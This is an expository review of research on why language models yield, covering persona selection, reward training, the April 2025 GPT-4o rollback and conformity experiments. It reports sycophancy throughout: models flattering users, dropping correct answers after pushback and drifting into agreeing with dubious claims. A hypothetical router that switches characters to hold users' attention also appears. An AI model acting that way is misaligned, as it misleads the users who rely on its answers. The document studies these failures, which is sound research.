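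Wu and colleagues first used a questionnaire in which models choose among six replies, one for each belief. On kinds of question not covered in training, such as how to cope or why something happened, models chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Training on neutral reactions did not reproduce the change. During training, the models played an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, but they kept 44% to 88% of the shift when the prompt described a helpful assistant or gave no role.

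Some of that shift may reflect a general tendency to favour certain kinds of sentence. When the researchers corrected for how probable each reply was after the bare prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Tests of behaviour are therefore more informative. Wu and colleagues tested behaviour in three models, again by comparing the probabilities of possible replies.

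| Behaviour | Versions compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" to factual questions | Incapable minus capable | +6.8 to +15.8 points |
| Stopping after being told an answer is wrong | Incapable minus capable | +9.2 to +13.9 points |
| Stating a need of one's own | Worthless minus worthy | −6.9 to −15.3 points |
| Changing an answer after pushback | Incapable minus capable | +11.3 to +47.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B, almost none in Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B |
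| Conforming to a user's wrong answer | All three pairs | No consistent change |

The first result is the clearest sign of a disposition, because training on reactions to late buses changed how readily the model gave answers it could produce. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the other version did.

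The results for social pressure are much weaker. Conformity to a user's wrong answer did not change, and only Llama became more likely to change its answer after pushback, though one might expect someone who feels incapable to defer to other people's answers. Perhaps yielding depends on other traits, such as agreeableness, which the study did not train. A new character can evidently change a model's confidence and persistence without making it more conformist.

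Wu and colleagues also tried describing the belief in a prompt instead of training it in. Across four tasks and four models, the prompt reproduced the effect in 14 of 16 combinations. Both exceptions were in Qwen3 8B, where only training increased "I don't know" answers and stopping after correction. They did not run the pushback or conformity tests with prompts. The similarity is unsurprising on the persona view, since a prompt and a training example can both select a character. But it also means that a single test cannot distinguish a lasting trait from a role prompted in that test. A behaviour counts as a disposition of the Assistant only if it persists after the prompt is removed.

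### When the character changes during a conversation

If a few lines of prompt can change the character, a user can change it too, even by accident. Understanding AI calls this persona drift. Once a model agrees with a false claim, its agreement becomes part of the text it is continuing, and the text now suggests a character who agrees. In the earlier example, one concession raised the weight on the obliging version from 50% to 86%, and a second would raise it to 97%.

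Researchers in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic set up long conversations between simulated users and three models. One of the models, Qwen 3 32B, at first resisted a user's dubious claims about AI consciousness, then began to agree and kept agreeing even after the user mentioned that family members were worried. Meanwhile, its internal activity moved away from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis. When the researchers pushed that activity back towards the Assistant end, the model behaved like an ordinary assistant again.

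The model became more agreeable as it became less like the Assistant, which casts doubt on the claim that yielding is one of the Assistant's own traits. The Assistant may be too obliging, in which case it would likely give way at the first objection, and developers would need to give it a different character. Or the model may not stay in the Assistant character reliably enough. It would then likely give way gradually over a long conversation, and developers would need to make the character more stable.

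Marks and colleagues can accommodate both, since in their account post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants and the conversation helps select among them. But the more the character depends on the conversation, the less the Assistant's traits help us predict its behavior, and the harder it is to distinguish the persona view from the view that models learn a context-dependent policy.

### Tendencies that belong to no character

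Some of a model's tendencies might not come from any character. Marks and colleagues describe a spectrum of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals itself. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own ends. In between, post-training might build a simple "router" that selects characters. A router trained to keep users engaged could switch between characters until it found one that held the user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. Similarly, a router could respond to every complaint by switching to a more agreeable character, so that the system as a whole had a disposition to yield even though none of its characters did.

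A coin-flip experiment suggests that post-training can affect more than the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues wrote an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced how the model portrayed the user, or the model itself may have acquired them. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the question.

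They say they are unsure how complete their account is. More reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, could create goals that belong to no character. They had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become much less useful in future. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona selection works but argues that it is already an incomplete account of how AI behaves.

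The small part of a model that post-training creates from scratch may be especially important for yielding. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of the internal features identified were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to refusing requests and responding to false information, the behaviours that obedience and conformity experiments measure. Yielding could therefore derive less from characters in human text than most of the Assistant's behaviour does.

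## The view that training taught models to defer

Post-training could also produce yielding directly, by rewarding it. On this view, people who compare a chatbot's replies tend to rate agreeable ones higher, and training on those ratings makes the model agree more often. A model that drops a correct answer after a complaint would be repeating behavior that was rewarded in training, whether or not its training text included Asch's conformity experiments. The view is compatible with the persona selection model, since rewards might work by selecting a deferential Assistant. It also predicts that assistants yield more than their base models and that changing the rewards changes how often they yield.

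### How ratings become deference

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. Preference training follows. Raters compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives higher scores to the kind of reply raters preferred. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, the result follows a standard formula:

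π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives reply *y* to some prompt, *r*(*y*) is the reward for that reply, and π(*y*) is its probability after training, once all the probabilities have been rescaled to add up to 1. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time, agreement gets one more unit of reward than correction, and β is 0.5. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into rewards, a gap of one unit means that raters choose the agreeing reply about 73% of the time. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, so the new rate of agreement is (0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8), or about 65%. If the starting model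 had agreed 1% of the time, the same reward would have raised the rate to only 7%. Training of this kind amplifies an existing tendency and has little effect where the starting model almost never agrees.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree more with false beliefs. If the reward has only a weak influence, agreement rises when agreeing replies earn more on average than correcting ones. If the influence is strong, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can be enough to raise it, even when corrections score better on average. This can happen even if raters don't mean to reward flattery, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will think the agreeing reply is right.

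Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with the user. They took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, but reduced it on the majority, where correction scored higher.

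### What raters and AI judges reward

The best-known evidence that raters favour agreement is from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. All five assistants they tested showed sycophancy. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. They then used GPT-4 to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic had collected with human ratings, and analysed which features predicted the ratings. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

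The same researchers examined the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 candidates for its high score. Reinforcement learning against the preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others, and the language model was already sycophantic before it began. Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human preferences were part of the cause.

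Newer work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three preference datasets with a grader that distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. If the reward gap in the worked example matched the odds in Anthropic's data, agreement would rise from 20% to about 34% instead of 65%.

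Much of this preference also appeared where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user was right. The datasets differed most when users made unjustified moral claims: Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A model trained on human preferences can therefore learn quite different lessons, depending on who rates the replies and what they think they are judging.

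Developers increasingly use AI judges instead of human raters, and the judges' instructions can introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading rubrics for 20 attractive-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model to satisfy either a rubric or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics and 36.9% with their opposites, and it was higher with the rubric for all 20 values. For 20 values chosen at random, it was higher with the rubric for some and with the opposite for others. So changing the reward does change deference, though only modestly in this experiment.

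Preference training can also increase deference when nobody has rewarded it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish its training data. The developers did the preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model using pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. In about half of the pairs, the "preferred" reply was simply the one written by a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the "rejected" reply came from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

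After this stage, OLMo abandoned correct answers 32% of the time, up from 12%. Almost nothing in the data looked sycophantic. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs contained a factual correction from the user, and the model never wrongly gave in to one. Blank and colleagues found a rate of 35% when they trained on the Qwen pairs alone, and 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected labels. The student model had evidently learned the difference between its two teacher models, including a difference that no individual reply showed. This is strong evidence that training can cause yielding, but raters who like agreement played no direct part in it.

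### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described an update that noticeably changed how much a model deferred to users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

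The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

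OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The trial is some evidence for the view that training taught models to defer, since users approved of a model that was too eager to please them.

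The episode is limited as evidence about causes because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish results for the thumbs-up reward alone. Memory may also have contributed. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with no retraining. The better-behaved version that OpenAI restored had also been through reinforcement learning. The episode therefore shows that the choice of rewards matters, but not whether GPT-4o would have been deferential without that training.

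### Base models against the assistants built from them

Answering that question requires a comparison with base models, and the results at first seem contradictory. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a version of Asch's experiment, with up to nine scripted participants, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small models. Instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reduced conformity in all four, whereas the deference view predicts an increase. The reduction was large for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and small for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models conformed little to begin with.

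But Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that base models generally gave in much less than assistants did to misleading cues, such as a casual hint or a fake earlier reply. Older results also conflict. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF made no difference. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

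In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) convincingly explain much of the disagreement. Counting changed answers doesn't separate how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They measured the model's lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one. They then measured how much a claim reduced the lead, which they call the push. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model favours Canberra over Sydney by 1 unit and an assistant favours it by 5. If "I think the answer is Sydney" reduces both leads by 2 units, only the base model switches, although the claim influenced both equally.

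Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from five model families. Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about two to twenty, usually with little gain in accuracy. Assistants therefore changed their answers less often than base models when a claim appeared in the prompt, even though the claim pushed them at least as hard. The larger lead probably also explains the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose scripted participants also answered before the model did. Their models, too, conformed less on questions they had answered confidently. But Zhu and colleagues did not measure the push, so post-training may also have taught their models to discount what peers say.

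Some deference clearly exists before post-training. Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested moved further towards an answer endorsed by a professor than towards one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time." They compared ten such pairs of claims across models and datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same claim had the stronger effect on both the released model and its base. However, the differences between sources were small in base models, where merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

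When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answer. Released assistants typically dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. If the user named a wrong alternative, post-trained models adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct gave up nearly all of even their firmest answers, which is hard to explain as a response to uncertainty. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers and resisted better than its base model, so post-training does not always have this effect.

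These results support the deference view for pushback in conversation but count against it for claims made in advance. They come mainly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

A much larger survey found less difference between base and released models. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints. They wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, usually a verdict on whether some action was wrong, and then had the user disagree. In most cases the model already gave way before post-training. The median change between base and released model was 11 percentage points, with some models giving way more often after post-training and others less. The method may explain part of the difference from the earlier results, because a model may abandon a verdict the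 researchers wrote more readily than a correct answer it produced itself.

The distinction between base models and assistants has also become less clear. Huang and Cai found that an opposing opinion raised OLMo 3 7B's rate of changed verdicts by 24 points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. After 2,000 more training steps, and after the developers had added instruction-style data, the increase was 59 points. A modern base model may have been trained on many examples of assistant behavior, and some of its deference may come from them. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low through pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points with supervised fine-tuning.

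Some evidence suggests that post-training strengthens mechanisms already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The ten early heads that contributed most to agreement in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. This difference is consistent with amplification, though the comparison covers only Llama 3.1 8B.

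### Which stage of post-training matters

Researchers who blame post-training usually mean preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on three models whose developers had released a checkpoint from every stage. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question as a user's rebuttals escalated. The second measured agreement with users' opinions, where 50% would be neutral. The third, on personal advice, measured habits such as validating users and accepting their framing. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

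| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Facts | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Facts | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
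| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, sycophantic advice and agreement with opinions had already risen well above the base model's level, while yielding on facts had fallen. The rebuttals in this test went on to offer arguments and citations, while those used by Yao and colleagues gave no reason, which may explain why the base scores on facts were high here despite the steadiness that Yao and colleagues observed. Base models also produced more malformed replies, which makes their scores less reliable.

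How much preference training increases yielding also depends on the test. For OLMo 3 7B, Yang and colleagues found that this stage increased yielding on factual questions by about 3 points, while Blank and colleagues found an increase of 20. Results for Tülu 3 are more consistent. Both groups found that its preference stage slightly reduced yielding on facts, and Yao and colleagues found that its supervised checkpoint yielded to objections more than any later one.

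Supervised fine-tuning may matter more partly because it exposed these models to more examples than preference training did, between 7 and 43 times as many by Yang and colleagues' estimate. The examples that most strongly activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy tended to come from datasets about personas, which fits the idea that training selects a character. But raters may still have had an indirect influence, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the supervised examples.

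### Swapping the training data

Swapping the later training between models separates its influence more cleanly from that of the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed. They first fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, three times on the same data, changing only the random seed. Individual biases varied somewhat between runs, but averaging over the runs recovered much of the original pattern. They then trained each base model on the other's instruction data and checked which models ended up with similar biases.

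Models with the same base resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data did. On a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. The researchers found the same pattern in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases, although a score of 0.104 still means the groups overlapped heavily. They did not test sycophancy, so their results suggest only by analogy that yielding comes from pretraining.

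Huang and Cai's results suggest that the analogy is imperfect. They studied which questions a released model yields on, as well as how often it yields. For Tülu 3 8B, they first predicted which questions it would yield on from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added that checkpoint's responses to pressure. The addition removed 85% of the remaining error when they used the model's own preference-stage checkpoint, and 19% when they used a model trained from the same base by a different route. Two assistants can therefore share a base model and yield about equally often, but on quite different questions.

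## The view that yielding is a policy that depends on context

On the policy view, a model has learned when to follow others, from human text, post-training or both. Whether it yields then depends in a regular way on who is speaking, what they know, who will see the answer and how uncertain the model is. An overall rate of yielding leaves out much of this pattern, because two assistants can yield equally often but on different questions.

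Almost any set of results can be described as a policy after the fact, so researchers have to test this view by its predictions. If it is correct, a model's pattern of yielding will reappear when they test it again in similar situations, and the model will respond more to the quality of the evidence than to irrelevant details of the prompt.

### If-then profiles

Personality psychologists once faced a similar problem. For decades they looked for people who were, for example, conscientious in every situation, but found only weak correlations between one situation and another. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued that psychologists had removed the evidence they needed by averaging behaviour across situations. Someone's behaviour can change a great deal between situations and still follow a stable "if-then" rule, such as doing X if A happens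 and Y if B happens.

Their main evidence came from a summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the children behaved in five situations: when another child teased them or made a friendly approach, and when an adult warned, punished or praised them. Each child's score was relative to the average child in that situation, which removed the effect the situation had on children in general. They then compared each child's profile across the situations in one sample of these events with the same child's profile in another. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression and 0.41 for compliance, but only 0.19 for friendly talk; noise would have given correlations near zero. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly,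 and a second child showed nearly the reverse.

By this standard, a model that yields to experts but not to strangers can have a stable disposition. To show that it does, researchers would have to measure the same profile again on new questions, which they have rarely done. The closest evidence is about overall rates of yielding. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, ranked 23 open models by how often a unanimous wrong group overturned their correct answers. The rankings on two multiple-choice tests were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97), but they correlated less with the ranking on a test of factual recall (0.74 and 0.65). Yi 1.5 34B, the steadiest model on both multiple-choice tests, gave up 63% of its correct answers on the recall test.

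### When yielding is the right answer

A model following a good policy would sometimes give way. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its own answer to a two-option question, and three peers, each right 70% of the time, all choose the other option. The odds that the model's answer is right start at 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. A peer disagrees with a right answer 30% of the time and with a wrong one 70% of the time, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7 for each independent peer. The odds fall to 4 × (0.3/0.7)³, or about 0.31, so the model should now be only about 24% confident in its own answer.

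If the three peers copied one source, they amount to one piece of evidence. The odds are then 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.71, so the model's own answer still has about a 63% chance of being correct. The model should yield when the peers are independent and keep its answer when they copied one source, although the peers' answers look exactly the same in both cases. Initial confidence also matters, since a model that started at 99% would still be at about 89% after hearing from three independent peers.

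Models handle copied evidence unevenly. According to *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Llama 3.2 and phi4 respond to the number of reports, even when the prompt includes a warning that they all come from one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro follows such a warning but ignores a false claim that the reports are independent, so information about sources only makes it more doubtful. Models can also discount evidence too much. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read three reports that shared a source label but had independent errors. In all 744 cases, their estimates were practically the same as if they had counted only the first report.

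*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) directly compares nine models' use of evidence with Bayes' rule. Each model received one clue of its own and the opinions of one to three advisers, and the prompt stated how often each source was right. A weight of 1 means the model used a piece of evidence exactly as the rule requires.

| Task | How often each source was right | Weight on own clue | Weight on advisers |
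|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |

The models were too cautious with good evidence and gave advisers too much weight when everyone's evidence was poor. The paper interprets the legal result as something like normative conformity. But the excess is small in practice, since a model using a weight of 1.55 treats an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right about 58% of the time. The tasks also differed in subject matter, so the change in weights may not be due to uncertainty.

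*BASIL* (2025) reports that when a model updates too little on the evidence, pressure from a user can push it closer to the rational answer by accident. A lower rate of yielding is therefore not always an improvement.

Hussain and Nielbo measured that drawback by also giving models peers who were right. One published remedy, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on a general-knowledge test, but it also made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction. All five methods that required an immediate answer showed a similar tradeoff, including one the researchers had designed to avoid it. Reasoning step by step improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects such as mathematics where a model could work out the answer. Prompts like these evidently change how readily a model yields without making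 it a better judge of its peers.

### How sure the model was

The policy view's simplest prediction is that a model will yield more when it is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They first asked a model each question 50 or 100 times and measured its uncertainty as entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of runs that gave each option. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 bit if the model splits evenly between two options. They then asked a shorter version of the question, offered the model a new, wrong option, and recorded how often it switched. The table shows how often, in percent, models switched on questions about economics and medical diagnosis, where "certain" means an entropy of 0.

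| Model | Economics, certain | Economics, uncertain | Diagnosis, certain | Diagnosis, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 13.5 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8 | 29.1 | 39.9 | 53.2 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 7.4 | 21.4 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0 | 60.6 | 48.9 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 18.1 |

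Uncertainty clearly matters, though much more for some models and subjects than for others. Guo and colleagues call the switches made under certainty "pure sycophancy" and compare them to normative conformity. That seems too strong, because the message used to obtain these figures only asked the model to consider another option. Nobody had endorsed that option, so the model had no one's opinion to defer to. Models generally switched more when the message attributed the option to an attending physician or a panel of economists.

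Hussain and Nielbo found the same relationship on a larger scale. A unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of correct answers on the general-knowledge test, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on factual recall, where a model has no way to check its memory. Across the 57 subjects of the general-knowledge test, conformity fell strongly as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.92). Some of the overturned answers were lucky guesses, but among answers that a model had already kept after one peer answered wrongly, the group still overturned 14.7% on general knowledge and 34.4% on science.

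Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, looked at single questions in more detail. They chose ten sentences with a missing word, in the style of an old American college entrance test, because filling a blank is as natural for a language model as comparing lines is for a person. Each of six models filled each blank 100 times. They then paired the model's most frequent word with a less frequent alternative in a multiple-choice question, which the model answered 100 times without peers and 100 times after up to ten "participants" had all given the less frequent word. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how far the whole distribution moved, even on questions where the most common answer stayed the same.

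The size of the shift depended on which word the participants chose. When ten participants chose a word the model sometimes wrote unprompted, the share of its answers matching theirs rose by an average of 49 percentage points. For words it had never written, the rise was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to its favourite, 24 if the meaning was partly shared and 0 if it was very different. In a sentence about a student facing trigonometry problems, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when asked without peers. After five participants said "anxiety", it chose that word 96% of the time, but it never chose "excitement", however many participants did.

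All six models followed this pattern, and none moved by more than 2 points on average towards a word with a very different meaning. They differed mainly in how far they moved towards words they already used, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In rare cases, a model moved away from the word its peers chose. One model described a gallery as almost "deserted" in 43% of its answers without peers, but in only 2% after five participants had chosen that word.

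Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label movement towards a model's own alternatives "informational" and movement towards new words "normative", but they do not claim that the models feel social pressure. The second label is doubtful, because a word can be plausible to a model without appearing in 100 attempts. "Anxiety" also fits the sentence, so choosing it is hardly a mistake like those in Asch's experiments.

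The measurements of lead and push by Yao and colleagues suggest a simpler account that could explain all this without a sophisticated policy. In this account, any mention of an answer gives it a fixed push, and the model yields when its lead is small. Such a model would yield more when unsure, even if it had never learned when to trust others. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers have to keep the question the same and change the speaker.

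### Who is speaking

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how four recent models responded to the same false claim when it was attributed to different sources. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed it more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate in the past. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. Neither a fixed tendency to yield nor a simple wish to please the user can explain these differences.

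Still, the differences between models were larger than the differences between sources. On a mixture of true and false suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Much of Opus 5's apparent resistance to users may be a general tendency not to revise its answers. Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in two small open models. Zeroing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed largely intact.

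In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had models play a senior associate at an audit firm who had to estimate figures such as how much a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills. The client's books always showed less than the audit team expected. After the model gave its estimate, someone told it the figure was too high or too low, without evidence. Wang tested eight models, some with more than one reasoning setting, for a total of twelve versions.

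The partner in charge significantly moved the average estimate in nine of the twelve versions, and a fellow associate in seven. The client's finance chief had much less influence. When he argued for the lower figure in the client's books, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates. A reviewer from another firm also moved the estimate in seven versions, although Wang had predicted that models would defer to colleagues and resist all outsiders. The models seem to have distinguished people with a stake in the result from people without one.

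The models also differed in the direction they moved. When the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 changed their estimates, they almost always moved towards the more cautious one, whereas Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 moved both ways. Wang found the same division whoever was speaking, which makes it one of the better candidates for a stable if-then profile in a language model. This finding does not rule out the persona view, since a character modelled on a good auditor would also distrust the client.

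### A vote with no right answer

On questions of fact, a model could follow others purely to be accurate. To test whether models also conform for social reasons, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no correct answer. The prompt put the model in a meeting where it and 19 other people would vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. In this scenario, the model had a private preference, such as the apple, and had informally asked several colleagues, who all preferred the banana. The model then voted.

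The researchers ran each condition 120 times for each number of colleagues and repeated the test with the fruits swapped. They counted how often the model voted with its colleagues and compared pairs of prompts that differed by a sentence or so. The comparisons involving performance reviews and future work both used named ballots.

| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more | Models that did not |
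|---|---|---|
| Everyone can see the model's name and vote, instead of a secret ballot | 4 of 6 | GPT-5.1, Llama 3.1 8B |
| The vote will count in the model's performance review, instead of not counting | 5 of 6 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| The colleagues are regular teammates, instead of people it will not work with again | 4 of 6 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B |
| The colleagues have examined the room's walls and lighting, instead of not having seen it | 5 of 6 | Llama 3.1 8B |

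GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 conformed more in all four comparisons. GPT-5.1's conformity barely changed with the named ballot, but it rose sharply when the vote counted in a performance review and also rose when the colleagues were regular teammates. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with its colleagues every time on named ballots, so its conformity could not rise further. Llama 3.1 8B never conformed, even when the colleagues knew more about the room, so it may have just repeated the preference in its prompt.

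Most of these models therefore respond to who will see their vote as well as to what others know, and each has its own pattern. The patterns all come from one trivial vote, so they may not carry over to other decisions.

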